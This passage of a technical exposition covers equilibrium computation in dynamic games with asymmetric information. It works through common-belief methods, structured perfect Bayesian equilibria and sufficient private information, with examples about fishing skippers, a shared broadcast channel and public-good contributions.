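Solving one stage game per common belief, rather than one per public history, can greatly reduce the computation. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, the state, player 2's noisy observation of it and the two actions are each 0 or 1, and all of them become public after one period. By the start of period 10 there are 16⁹, or about 69 billion, possible public histories. But the common belief depends only on whether the previous actions matched and, if they did, on the previous state, so there are only three possible beliefs and three stage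 games to solve for that period. In other games the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with time, but the algorithm still does better than a search through all strategies, whose number grows doubly exponentially.

### Which games qualify

Nayyar and colleagues show that the following information structures meet both assumptions.

| Structure | Common information at time t | Private information at time t | Why actions give nothing away |
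|---|---|---|---|
| One-step delayed sharing | All observations and actions up to t − 1 | Each player's current observation | The observation behind an action becomes public along with it |
| One-directional delay | Player 1's observations up to t, player 2's up to t − 1, all actions up to t − 1 | Player 2's current observation | Player 1 has nothing to reveal, and player 2's observation becomes public with the action |
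| One player controls the state | Player 1's observations up to t and actions up to t − 1, player 2's observations up to t − d | Player 2's last d observations | Player 1 does not see player 2's actions, which do not affect the state |
| Nobody controls the state | Both players' observations up to t − d | Each player's last d observations | The players do not see one another's actions, which affect only payoffs |
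| Global and local states | The global state up to t, all actions up to t − 1 | Each player's current local state | The next states do not depend on the local state behind the action |

Under one-step sharing, the strategies drop out of the formula for F because the public data z(t+1) contain p₁, p₂, a₁ and a₂. Every term in the sum therefore has the same factor γ₁(a₁ | p₁) · γ₂(a₂ | p₂), which rescaling cancels.

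Beliefs also do not depend on strategies in some variations of these games. When player 1 controls the state, player 1's observations may become public one period late. In the structure with global and local states, the players may share a noisy observation of the global state instead of seeing it exactly. The state may also have two independent parts, one that the players control and all observe, and another that they observe privately but cannot influence. The condition holds trivially when all information is public, because the common belief is then the same as in a single-player problem.

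### An example with global and local states

In the structure with global and local states, each player privately sees a local state that nature redraws every period. Its distribution may depend on the previous global state and the previous actions, but not on previous local states.

Two skippers fish the same waters for two days. The global state is the fish stock, which both skippers can see is either plentiful or depleted. Each also sees whether the other's boat goes out. When the stock is plentiful, a boat that goes out alone catches fish worth 6, and if both go out each catches 4. When it is depleted, they catch nothing. A trip costs 1 or 5, and only the boat's own skipper knows that day's cost. Fishing wears out the gear, so the cost on day 2 is 5 with probability 3/4 for a boat that fished on day 1 and 1/4 for one that stayed in port. If both boats fish on day 1, the stock is depleted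 on day 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise it remains plentiful. On day 1 the stock is plentiful and each boat's cost is 5 with probability 3/4.

On day 2, the common belief follows from the current stock and yesterday's actions. Nobody needs to know why a skipper stayed in port, because yesterday's cost has no bearing on today's. If the stock is depleted, neither boat goes out and both skippers earn 0. If it is plentiful, a skipper with a cost of 1 earns 5 alone or 3 in company, and always goes out. A skipper with a cost of 5 earns 1 alone or −1 in company, and so gains by going out only if the other boat goes out with probability below 1/2. The stage games have these equilibria:

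| Who fished on day 1 | Probability that the cost is 5 | Equilibrium on day 2 | Expected payoff on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 for both | Each goes out only at a cost of 1 | 2.625 each |
| Skipper 1 only | 3/4 for skipper 1, 1/4 for skipper 2 | Skipper 1 goes out only at a cost of 1, skipper 2 always | 0.75 for skipper 1, 3.5 for skipper 2 |
| Both | 3/4 for both | Each goes out at a cost of 1, and with probability 1/3 at a cost of 5 | 1 each |

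In the last row, each boat goes out with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so a skipper with a cost of 5 is indifferent.

The day 1 payoffs include these values. If both boats fish, each skipper expects 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 from day 2, because the stock may be depleted. For a skipper whose day 1 cost is 5, going out brings a total of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 if the other boat also goes out, and 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 if it does not. Staying in port brings 3.5 and 2.625 respectively, so it is better in both cases. At a cost of 1, going out brings 3.5 or 5.75, and staying in port again brings 3.5 or 2.625. Going out is strictly better because the other skipper stays in port whenever their cost is 5. In equilibrium, each skipper goes out on day 1 only at a cost of 1, and expects to earn about 3.43 over the two days.

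The skippers hold the same belief on day 1 as on day 2 after both have fished, but they behave differently. At a cost of 5, they sometimes go out on day 2 but never on day 1, when staying in port still improves the gear and protects the stock.

### Equilibria that the algorithm misses

The stage game after both boats have fished has two more equilibria, in each of which one skipper always goes out and the other does so only at a cost of 1. The algorithm works with any of the three, but it has to assign one pair of prescriptions to each belief in each period, which rules out some reasonable behaviour. Suppose the game lasts three days and both boats fish on day 2. If exactly one boat stayed in port on day 1, its skipper could be the one who always goes out on day 3, and neither skipper would gain by deviating. The algorithm cannot find an equilibrium like this, because what happened on day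 1 no longer affects the stock, the costs or the payoffs.

The method also misses equilibria that rest on empty threats. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014), which extends the method to games with Gaussian noise, gives an example with one-step sharing. Two players each act in the first period, and player 2 acts again in the second. Both want the final state to be close to zero and dislike large actions. The game has a single common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, but it also has a continuum of other Nash equilibria, in which player 2 adds to the second action λ times the difference between player 1's actual action and the expected one. Player 1 never deviates in equilibrium, so the adjustment is always zero, but the prospect of it changes which action is best for player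 1.

When λ = 0, which gives the equilibrium that the algorithm finds, the expected costs are about 1.85 for player 1 and 2.14 for player 2, according to the formulas of Gupta and colleagues. (Their printed figures for this case are slightly lower because they omit the cost of the first-period actions.) As λ grows without limit, the costs tend to 2.20 and 2.01, so player 2 gains at player 1's expense. But player 2 would lose by making the adjustment after a real deviation, so these equilibria prescribe suboptimal play after some public histories.

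If player 2 cannot see player 1's action in this example, only the equilibrium with λ = 0 remains, even though beliefs then depend on strategies. Strategy independence is therefore sufficient for the method but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. In zero-sum games, the missing equilibria do not affect payoffs, because each player's expected payoff is the same in all equilibria.

### Why a delay of two periods is too long

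In a variant of the fishing example, each boat's cost stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9 and becomes public only after two days. Yesterday, skipper 2's cost was equally likely to be 1 or 5, and skipper 2 stayed in port. If skipper 1 thinks that skipper 2 goes out exactly when the cost is 1, then skipper 1 infers that yesterday's cost was 5 and that today's is 5 with probability 0.9. If skipper 1 thinks that skipper 2 stays in port at any cost, that probability is 1/2. The common belief therefore depends on the strategy attributed to skipper 2, even though the public history is the same. In the formula for F, the sum includes both of yesterday's possible costs. When the strategy depends on the cost, the factor γ₂(a₂ | p₂) differs between them, so it does not cancel as it does under one-step sharing.

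Beliefs can still depend on strategies when news of actions is delayed as well. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) works through a team example by Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand. Nature draws two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Player 2 knows x₂ and chooses a = g(x₂). A period later, both numbers are public but a is not, and player 1 chooses b. The team wants to minimize (x₁ + x₂ − a − b)² + b², so the best b is (x₁ + x₂ − a)/2. The common belief puts probability 1 on a = g(x₂), so player 1 should choose x₁/2 if g(x₂) = x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 if g(x₂) = 0.

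Hans Witsenhausen asserted that teams whose members share data after a fixed delay, however long, could replace the shared data with a belief that does not depend on strategies. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis recount that Varaiya and Walrand proved this for a delay of one period and disproved it for longer delays. With longer delays, teams can still use the common belief if they calculate it from the rules they have agreed on.

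In a game, a player may gain by secretly breaking the expected rules, which Gupta and colleagues describe as an incentive to "deceive" the other player. Suppose everyone expects skipper 2 to go out exactly when the cost is 1, but fictitious player 2 secretly prescribed staying in port whatever the cost. Fictitious player 1 now thinks that the cost is 5 with probability 0.9, whereas fictitious player 2 knows that the probability is 1/2. To choose the next prescription well, fictitious player 2 may need both 1/2, to judge the true situation, and 0.9, to predict what the other side will do. The best response to a strategy based on the common belief may then depend on more than that belief, so the argument that made the belief a state no longer holds.

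## Backward induction when observed actions reveal private information

Backward induction can still work when the common belief depends on strategies. It works in an important class of games in which each player sees their own type exactly, the types evolve independently given the actions, and all actions are public.

Two groups at the University of Michigan found the method in 2015, independently according to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018). Ouyang and colleagues call the resulting equilibria common information based perfect Bayesian equilibria (CIB-PBE), while Vasal and colleagues call them structured perfect Bayesian equilibria (SPBE). Both are belief-based equilibria, in which a player's action depends only on the common belief and that player's current type.

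### The belief update

Let Xᵢ(t) be player i's type. The initial types are independent, and given the current types x and actions a, the next types have probability

P(x′ | x, a) = P(x₁′ | x₁, a) · P(x₂′ | x₂, a) · … · P(x_N′ | x_N, a).

Payoffs may depend on everyone's types. Vasal and colleagues prevent payoffs from revealing private information by assuming either that players see them only after the game or that each player's payoff depends only on the actions and that player's own type. Ouyang and colleagues also allow a public state and noisy public signals about the types, but the formulas below omit both.

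Let πᵢ be the common belief about player i's current type. Suppose everyone expects player i to use the prescription γᵢ, which gives action aᵢ the probability γᵢ(aᵢ | xᵢ) at type xᵢ. After the actions a, Bayes' rule gives

πᵢ′(xᵢ′) = Σ πᵢ(xᵢ) γᵢ(aᵢ | xᵢ) P(xᵢ′ | xᵢ, a) ÷ Σ πᵢ(xᵢ) γᵢ(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where both sums run over xᵢ. Call this update F. It first weighs each type by how likely that type was to take the observed action, and then applies the dynamics.

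Suppose a firm's cost is equally likely to be high or low, and stays the same next month with probability 0.9. Its rivals expect it to cut its price with probability 1 if its cost is low and 1/4 if its cost is high. If it cuts the price, they conclude that its cost was low with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, and will be low next month with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they had expected a price cut whether its cost was high or low, both probabilities would have been 0.5.

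### One belief per player

The update treats each player separately because the common belief is always a product of one belief per player. To see why, write out the probability of a complete course of types and actions. It consists of one factor for each player i,

P(xᵢ(1)) · gᵢ(aᵢ(1) | xᵢ(1)) · P(xᵢ(2) | xᵢ(1), a(1)) · gᵢ(aᵢ(2) | a(1), xᵢ(1), xᵢ(2)) · …,

multiplied together. Once the actions are known, player i's factor contains no other player's type. Conditioning on the actions therefore only rescales each factor, and the types remain independent given the public history.

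With independent types, ten numbers describe the common belief about ten players with two possible types each, whereas a general distribution over their 1,024 combinations of types would need 1,023. A player's own type also gives no information about anyone else's, so all the other players hold the same belief about player i, and player i knows that belief. If types were dependent, player 1's type would be evidence about player 2's. Player 2 would then need a belief about player 1's private belief, player 1 would need a belief about that belief, and so on. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) describes this chain, which continues for as long as the beliefs are private.

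The formula for F fails if the prescription gave the observed action probability zero. Vasal and colleagues then draw no inference from the action and move the old belief forward using the dynamics, which keeps what earlier actions revealed. Ouyang and colleagues allow any new belief that the signalling-free belief does not rule out, and suggest the signalling-free belief as a simple choice, though it discards everything earlier actions revealed. Strategies in their model may therefore depend on the signalling-free belief as well as the common belief.

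As in the pricing example, the choice of rule can change the set of equilibria. Under both rules, however, all players still share one belief, in which the types are independent. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) recounts that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole required this in their original definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for games with observed actions and independent types.

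### Why belief-based replies suffice

A search restricted to belief-based strategies is useful only if no player can do better with a more complicated one. In a result about teams, Vasal and colleagues show that players can achieve any feasible expected payoffs with belief-based strategies. Their proof uses a common coordinator who draws everyone's prescriptions at random. The coordinator may have to change all the strategies at once, so this kind of result does not rule out a profitable deviation by one player.

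The method depends on the closure lemma of Ouyang and colleagues. By this lemma, if all other players use belief-based strategies, and everyone updates the common belief by a fixed rule consistent with the expected strategies, then player i has a belief-based best reply. It is a best reply after every history, among all strategies, including those that use the full record of past actions and types.

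The proof shows that player i faces a Markov decision process whose state is the pair (xᵢ, π). The other players' types are distributed according to π, and those players choose their actions based on their types and π. Player i's expected payoff this period therefore depends only on xᵢ, π and player i's own action aᵢ. Player i's next type depends on xᵢ and everyone's actions, and the next common belief depends on π and everyone's actions. Nothing else in the past matters, so by the standard theory of Markov decision processes, player i has an optimal strategy that uses only xᵢ and π.

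The argument requires the belief update to use the prescription that the other players *expect* from player i, even if player i deviates, because they see only the action and not the prescription that produced it. The same holds in the stopping game of De Angelis and colleagues, where the receiving player's belief evolves as if the paying player followed the equilibrium, even if the paying player deviates, at least until the game stops.

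A deviating player still has all the information they need. The component πᵢ may describe player i's type poorly, but player i sees the type directly and uses πᵢ only to predict how the others will behave. Fictitious player 2 in the fishing example lacked this advantage because fictitious players do not see private information.

### Solving one period at a time

Player i's expected payoff from time t onward, V_{i,t}(π, xᵢ), now depends on the player's type xᵢ as well as the common belief π.

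1. Set V_{i,T+1} to zero for every player.
2. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1 and every possible common belief π, find prescriptions γ̃ = (γ̃₁, …, γ̃_N) such that, for every player i and type xᵢ, the choice γᵢ(· | xᵢ) = γ̃ᵢ(· | xᵢ) maximises

   E[ uᵢ(X(t), A(t)) + V_{i,t+1}(F(π, γ̃, A(t)), Xᵢ(t+1)) | xᵢ ].

Player i draws an action from γᵢ(· | xᵢ), while the others' types follow π and their actions follow γ̃₋ᵢ. The prescriptions for π at time t are then γ̃, and the maximum is V_{i,t}(π, xᵢ).

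A forward pass then produces the equilibrium as in the strategy-independent case, except that the players now need the recorded prescriptions to update the belief as well as to choose their actions.

Step 2 is harder than finding an equilibrium of an ordinary Bayesian game, because γ̃ᵢ is both player i's best choice and the rule by which the others interpret player i's action. Ouyang and colleagues separate these roles by treating the update rule as a separate unknown, ψ. The prescriptions must be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the stage game given ψ, and ψ must follow from the prescriptions by Bayes' rule. They compare the difficulty of each such problem to that of finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-period game.

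When player i maximises over γᵢ, the γ̃ᵢ inside F has to stay fixed. If the chosen γᵢ replaced it, as in a one-player problem, a player could change the meaning of an action merely by deciding in private what they would have done with a different type. Vasal and colleagues emphasise that keeping γ̃ᵢ fixed in the update makes player i's problem a Markov decision process.

If step 2 has a solution at every belief, which is not guaranteed, the algorithm produces a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues prove the converse, that every SPBE satisfies these equations at all the beliefs it can reach. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of periods, rather than exponentially as with strategies that use full histories. But each period still involves a continuum of beliefs, so a numerical solution usually has to work on a grid.

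### The broadcast-channel game

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the method with two users who share a channel for two periods. Each user's queue holds at most one packet, and only that user knows whether it is full. In each period, a new packet arrives for each user with probability 0.5. If exactly one user transmits, the packet gets through and leaves the queue, and both users receive a payoff of 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and stay in their queues. A packet that arrives when the queue is still full is lost, which lowers that user's payoff by 2. Keeping a packet therefore lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. Both users see who transmitted, and a user with an empty queue cannot transmit.

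Suppose the other user transmits with probability q in the last period. A user with a packet who transmits earns 1 if the channel is free and −1 after a collision, for an expected payoff of 1 − 2q. A user who keeps the packet has an expected payoff of q − 1, so transmitting is better if q is below 2/3.

Let πᵢ be the common belief that user i has a packet. The equilibrium in period 2 depends on whether each belief is below 2/3:

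| π₁ | π₂ | Who transmits, given a packet | User 1's value with a packet | User 1's value without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Below 2/3 | Both | 1 − 2π₂ | π₂ |
| Below 2/3 | At least 2/3 | Only user 2 | π₂ − 1 | π₂ |
| At least 2/3 | Below 2/3 | Only user 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 2/3 | At least 2/3 | User i with probability (2/3)/πᵢ | −1/3 | 2/3 |

In the last row, each user transmits with overall probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent. That row has two other equilibria, each with only one user transmitting, but Ouyang and colleagues select the symmetric one.

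The values jump when a belief crosses the threshold. Suppose π₂ is 1/2 and π₁ rises past 2/3. User 2 stops transmitting, so user 1's value rises from 0 to 1 if user 1 has a packet and falls from 1/2 to 0 if not. The stage game has only one equilibrium on either side of the threshold, so choosing a different equilibrium would not remove the jump.

What happens in period 1 determines these beliefs. After a collision, both users certainly have packets, so both beliefs are 1. After a success, the sender's queue is empty until a new packet arrives, so the belief about the sender is 1/2. These two conclusions follow from the physics of the channel. The conclusion from silence depends on the strategy. If user i transmits a packet with probability β, the belief after silence is

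[πᵢ(1 − β) + (1 − πᵢ)/2] ÷ (1 − πᵢβ).

The first term covers a packet that user i held back, and the second covers a packet that has since arrived at an empty queue. If πᵢ is initially 1/2, the result is 3/4 when user i never transmits and 1/2 when user i always transmits a packet.

Ouyang and colleagues solve period 1 numerically for all initial beliefs. When both beliefs start at 1/2, a solution by hand is also possible. Suppose that user 2 always transmits a packet. The table compares user 1's options over both periods, when user 1 has a packet:

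| What user 2 expects of user 1 | Belief about user 1 after silence | Payoff from transmitting | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmits any packet | 1/2 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
| Always stays silent | 3/4 | −0.04 | 0.5 |

Transmitting leads to a collision half the time, which gives a payoff of −1 now and a continuation value of −1/3. Otherwise it gives a payoff of 1 now and a continuation value of 1/4. Staying silent gives a payoff of 0 or −1 now with equal probability. If the belief after silence is 1/2, both users transmit their packets in period 2 and user 1's value is 0. If the belief is 3/4, user 2 stays silent and user 1's value is 1.

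User 1 therefore does best to do what user 2 expects, whether that is to transmit or to stay silent. User 2 gains by transmitting in both cases, so both are equilibria. The players' expected payoffs, before they see their queues, are about 0.35 each in the equilibrium where user 1 transmits and 0.75 each in the one where user 1 stays silent.

The first row also shows how the algorithm evaluates a deviation. If user 1 has a packet but stays silent, user 2 concludes that user 1's queue was empty and now holds a packet with probability 1/2, while user 1 knows that the probability is 1. The algorithm arrives at −0.5 by calculating the payoffs from user 1's knowledge and predicting what user 2 will do from user 2's mistaken belief.

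If user 2 still transmits every packet, user 1 does not mix between the two actions in any equilibrium. User 1 would mix only if the payoff from silence were −0.04. But as the expected probability of transmission rises past 1/2, the belief after silence falls below 2/3, and the payoff from silence jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 without taking any value in between. This stage still has a solution, but in other games such a jump can leave a stage without one.

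### A public good over two periods

Vasal and colleagues apply their algorithm to a game adapted from Fudenberg and Tirole's textbook. In each of two periods, two players decide simultaneously whether to contribute to a public good. Both earn 1 if at least one contributes, and anyone who contributes pays their private cost. Each player's cost is 1.2 with probability 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise, independently of the other's, and stays the same in both periods.

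In period 2, a player with a high cost never contributes. A player with a low cost earns 0.8 by contributing, and otherwise earns the probability that the other contributes. Let πᵢ now be the belief that player i's cost is high. Vasal and colleagues use the following equilibria:

- If both beliefs are below 0.2, a low-cost player i contributes with probability 0.8/(1 − πᵢ), which makes the other player indifferent.
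- If one belief is below 0.2 and the other above, only the player believed more likely to have a low cost contributes, provided that their cost is in fact low.
- If both beliefs are above 0.2, every low-cost player contributes.

A player can therefore gain in period 2 by appearing to have a high cost, because the other player may then provide the good. In period 1, the player weighs this gain against the immediate benefit of contributing.

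In one equilibrium, player 1 never contributes in period 1, and player 2 contributes exactly when player 2's cost is low. Player 2's action therefore fully reveals that cost, while the belief about player 1 stays at 0.1. A low-cost player 2 earns 0.8 in each period by contributing, or 1.6 in total. If player 2 instead passed as a high-cost player by not contributing, a low-cost player 1 would contribute in period 2, but player 2 would earn nothing in period 1 and only 0.9 in period 2. A low-cost player 1 expects 1.7 from relying on player 2 and 1.6 from contributing. Another equilibrium reverses the players' roles.

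The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each low-cost player contributes in period 1 with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.9 × 1.2) ≈ 0.74. A contribution reveals a low cost. After no contribution, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a high cost from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26) ≈ 0.3. (Vasal and colleagues' printed formula for this belief gives about 0.13, which is inconsistent with their strategies.) A low-cost player who contributes earns 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total. If the player does not contribute, the other player does with probability 2/3. The first player then earns 1 in each period, because the other, now known to have a low cost, contributes again. Otherwise the first player earns nothing in period 1 and 0.8 in period 2. The expected total is also 1.6, so a low-cost player is willing to randomise.

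In two-period games with observed actions and independent types, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Tirole define it, also meets the stricter standard of sequential equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) uses this result for games with one sender and one receiver.

### Games without a last period

With an infinite horizon, backward induction has no starting point. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, replace it with a single equation. The dynamics and payoffs are the same in every period, and a payoff received t periods from now counts δᵗ times as much as one received today, where the discount factor δ is below 1. The unknowns are a value function Vᵢ for each player and a rule that assigns prescriptions γ̃ to each belief π. For every player i, type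 xᵢ and belief π, the choice γᵢ(· | xᵢ) = γ̃ᵢ(· | xᵢ) must maximise

E[ uᵢ(X, A) + δ Vᵢ(F(π, γ̃, A), Xᵢ′) | π, xᵢ ],

and the maximum must equal Vᵢ(π, xᵢ). Here Xᵢ′ is player i's next type. The rule from beliefs to prescriptions never changes, but behaviour can still change over time because the belief does.

In a one-player problem, each substitution into such an equation shrinks any error by a factor of δ, so repeated substitution converges to the unique solution. That argument fails here because γ̃ is not simply the result of a maximisation. Sinha and Anastasopoulos instead assume that a bounded solution exists and show that it gives an equilibrium. They cut the game off after T periods and give each player a final payoff of Vᵢ. Backward induction then gives Vᵢ as the value in every earlier period, so no deviation can earn more than Vᵢ in the shortened game. The payoffs of the shortened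 and infinite games differ by at most a constant times δᵀ, which vanishes as T grows, so no deviation is profitable in the infinite game.

The equation has been solved numerically for the public-goods game, with the same two costs and discount factors δ of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. At δ = 0, only the current period counts, and a high-cost player never contributes. A low-cost player holds back only when the other player is likely to have a low cost and therefore to contribute.

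As δ rises, players start using their actions to influence beliefs. A low-cost player who already seems likely to have a high cost declines to contribute at more beliefs, in order to appear high-cost and get the other player to contribute. Some high-cost players begin to contribute, at a loss of 0.2 in the current period, when the other player probably has a high cost but they themselves seem likely to have a low one. Sinha and Anastasopoulos interpret this as coordination, in which a player accepts the loss in the hope of gaining 1 from the other's contribution in a later period.

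Despite their attempts to mislead each other, players in simulations at δ = 0.95 learned each other's costs almost perfectly within a few rounds, from nearly every initial belief. Their actions corrected even an initial belief that strongly favoured the wrong cost.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos judge how well the players coordinate by comparing the equilibrium payoffs at δ = 0.95 with two benchmarks. If two players with the same cost x arranged for exactly one of them to contribute in each period, sharing the burden equally, each would earn 1 − x/2 per period. If they instead randomised independently, each could earn at most (1 − x/2)² per period.

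| Player's cost | Independent randomisation | Equilibrium, across all beliefs | Perfect coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.395 | 0.40 |

Equilibrium payoffs are close to those under perfect coordination, even though the players can communicate only through their contributions. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks assume that both players have the same cost, while the equilibrium values average over a player's beliefs about the other's cost. The numerical search also found only symmetric solutions, so the figures do not cover equilibria like the one in the two-period game where only one player reveals their cost.

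## Hidden actions and noisy private observations

Two companies that pump water from the same aquifer both influence its water level, which is the state of the game. Neither sees how much the other pumps. Each has rough readings from its own wells, and a public gauge may give both a little more information. The method for private types requires players to see their own types exactly and to see one another's actions, so it does not cover this game. Ouyang and colleagues drop both requirements in their 2023 paper. In their model, players jointly control the state X(t) and learn about one another's actions only through noisy private observations Yᵢ(t) and common observations Z(t).

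An earlier economics paper, *Dynamic Games With Hidden Actions and Hidden States* (Cole, 1998), studies a simpler case in which each player influences a state that the other players cannot see. It gives an algorithm for the sequential equilibria in which private information matters only through the privately observed state. *On Stochastic Dynamic Games with Delayed Sharing Information Structure* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2016) combines hidden actions with imperfect observations that become public after a delay.

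### What hidden actions break

Suppose two workers share a project. Each is skilled with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and knows only their own skill. Each decides in private whether to work, and the project succeeds if at least one of them works. Both see the result. Each expects the other to work exactly when skilled.

After a success, three combinations of skills remain, all equally likely, so an outsider thinks that worker 2 is skilled with probability 2/3. Worker 1 also knows their own skill and action. If worker 1 is unskilled and did not work, then worker 2 must have worked and is certainly skilled. If worker 1 is skilled and worked, that is enough to explain the success, and the probability that worker 2 is skilled stays at 1/2. The skills, which were independent before the project, become dependent because one public signal depends on both hidden actions. If the actions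 were public, the skills would stay independent, since each action would be evidence about only one worker.

Worker 1's past action also becomes private information. If a skilled worker 1 secretly shirked and then saw a success, they know that worker 2 is skilled. Had they worked, the same success would not have told them this. When types are private but actions are public, the only private information a player needs is their current type. When actions are hidden, the player may also need the record of their past actions and observations, which grows every period.

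### Compressing private histories

The method starts by replacing each player's private information Pᵢ(t) with a summary Sᵢ(t), which Ouyang and colleagues call sufficient private information. The summaries must meet three conditions:

1. Sᵢ(t) is a function of what player i knows, and all players know the function.
2. Player i can update it from the latest data alone: Sᵢ(t+1) = φᵢ(Sᵢ(t), Yᵢ(t+1), Z(t+1), Aᵢ(t)).
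3. If all players act only on their summaries and the common information, then P(x, s₋ᵢ | sᵢ, c) = P(x, s₋ᵢ | pᵢ, c), where s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' summaries.

The last condition requires player i's summary to predict the state and the other players' summaries as accurately as player i's full private history does. Player i does not have to predict the rest of the other players' histories, because those players do not act on it. The information player i must remember therefore depends on what the other players' summaries contain. If player 2 acted on an old observation, player 1 might have to remember an old observation of their own that helps to guess it.

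When types are private and independent and actions are public, a player's current type meets the conditions. If one player sees the state and the other has no private information, the current state meets them for the first player, and the second needs no summary. The complete private history always meets the conditions, so a summary always exists, but a short one may not.

Noisy observations make it hard to find a short summary of a player's private history. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, consider players who each set one component of the next state and receive noisy observations of the whole state. They propose the player's last action and latest observation as the summary. This omits useful information if player 2 tends to repeat actions. Suppose player 2 always repeats the first action,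 which was equally likely to be either of two, and each of player 1's observations of it is independently correct with probability 0.8. One observation identifies the action with probability 0.8, but two matching observations identify it with probability 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94, so player 1 should remember the earlier observation too.

The conditions can also allow players to discard information that would be useful if they all used it. In an example based on one from Ouyang and colleagues, two players each privately see a fair coin, and the state records whether the coins match. Each player then calls heads or tails. Both earn 1 if the calls match and the coins match, or if the calls differ and the coins differ. If each calls the side their own coin shows, they always earn 1. But one coin alone gives no information about the state, so empty summaries meet all three conditions. If both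 players ignore their coins, they earn 1 half the time, and neither can do better by deviating alone. Ouyang and colleagues accept such losses because they want an equilibrium that can be computed, whereas a team would want the best joint plan.

### A common belief for each player

Next, the players compress the common information into beliefs about the state and everyone's summaries. A single common belief is no longer enough. After the workers succeed, that belief assigns probability zero to "worker 1 is skilled and shirked", because nobody expects a skilled worker to shirk. A skilled worker 1 who shirked therefore cannot use it to find the probability that worker 2 is skilled, since Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

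Ouyang and colleagues therefore use one belief for each player. The belief π⁽ⁱ⁾ is computed from the common information as if player i chose every action with equal probability while the others followed their expected strategies σⱼ. After a common observation z′, it gives the new state x′ and summaries s′ a probability proportional to

Σ π⁽ⁱ⁾(x, s) · (1/mᵢ) · Π_{j≠i} σⱼ(aⱼ | sⱼ, π) · P(x′, y′, z′ | x, a).

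Here mᵢ is the number of actions player i has, and π is the list of all the players' beliefs (π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᴺ⁾). The sum covers every old state, old summary, action and private observation that would lead to s′.

Nobody expects player i to act at random. The assumption only ensures that π⁽ⁱ⁾ covers whatever player i may have done, and it causes no error, because a player's belief given everything they know does not depend on their own strategy. To obtain that belief, player i keeps the part of π⁽ⁱ⁾ that matches the actual summary sᵢ and rescales it:

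P(x, s₋ᵢ | hᵢ) = π⁽ⁱ⁾(x, sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ÷ Σ π⁽ⁱ⁾(x̂, sᵢ, ŝ₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all states x̂ and all possible summaries ŝ₋ᵢ of the others.

Worker 1's skill, worker 1's action and worker 2's skill form eight equally likely combinations. A success rules out the two in which worker 1 shirked and worker 2 is unskilled. If worker 1 is skilled and shirked, the only remaining combination has a skilled worker 2, so the probability that worker 2 is skilled is 1. If worker 1 is skilled and worked, two combinations remain, one with a skilled worker 2 and one with an unskilled worker 2, so the probability is 1/2.

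Every player can compute the whole list π from the common information and the expected strategies. A secret deviation changes neither the update rule nor what the others conclude from it. Suppose worker 1 is skilled but shirks, worker 2 is unskilled, and the project fails. Worker 2 then wrongly believes that worker 1 is unskilled and will act on that belief next time. Worker 1 knows both workers' true skills and what worker 2 believes, and can therefore correctly predict worker 2's next action and work out whether shirking is worthwhile. In an equilibrium, shirking must not make worker 1 better off.

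A common observation sometimes has probability zero under the other players' strategies, whatever player i did. Ouyang and colleagues then reset π⁽ⁱ⁾ to equal probabilities for all combinations of state and summaries, though any other fixed rule would do. The reset may give positive probability to physically impossible states, such as a machine that is broken just after a successful repair. Such beliefs are allowed in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium but not in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

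The beliefs also take many more numbers to describe than before. If each worker's summary consists of their skill and last action, there are 16 combinations of summaries, so the two beliefs take 30 numbers. Two numbers would be enough if actions were public.

### Solving backward

A sufficient information based (SIB) strategy σᵢ chooses player i's action based on sᵢ and π. As with private types, if all the other players use SIB strategies, player i has a best reply that is also an SIB strategy. Player i's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, rather than the fully observable one that arises with private types, and its hidden part consists of the state and the other players' summaries. Player i can choose optimally using only sᵢ and π because they determine player i's belief about the hidden part.

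The calculation tests a candidate profile σ together with the update rule ψ that it implies. It starts in the last period and, for each possible list π, considers a stage game in which player i knows sᵢ, takes beliefs from π⁽ⁱ⁾ and earns

uᵢ(X(t), A(t)) + V_{i,t+1}(ψ(π, Z(t+1)), Sᵢ(t+1)).

If the candidate's rules for period t are a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of this stage game for every π, they determine the values for period t − 1. A candidate whose rules meet this condition in every period is an equilibrium of the whole game, which Ouyang and colleagues call a SIB-BNE.

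Each stage game is finite, so it has an equilibrium once ψ is fixed. But that equilibrium may differ from the strategies used to derive ψ, in which case the players would be interpreting public signals with the wrong strategies. A solution requires an equilibrium that matches the strategies used to derive ψ, and one may not exist.

### Alice and Bob

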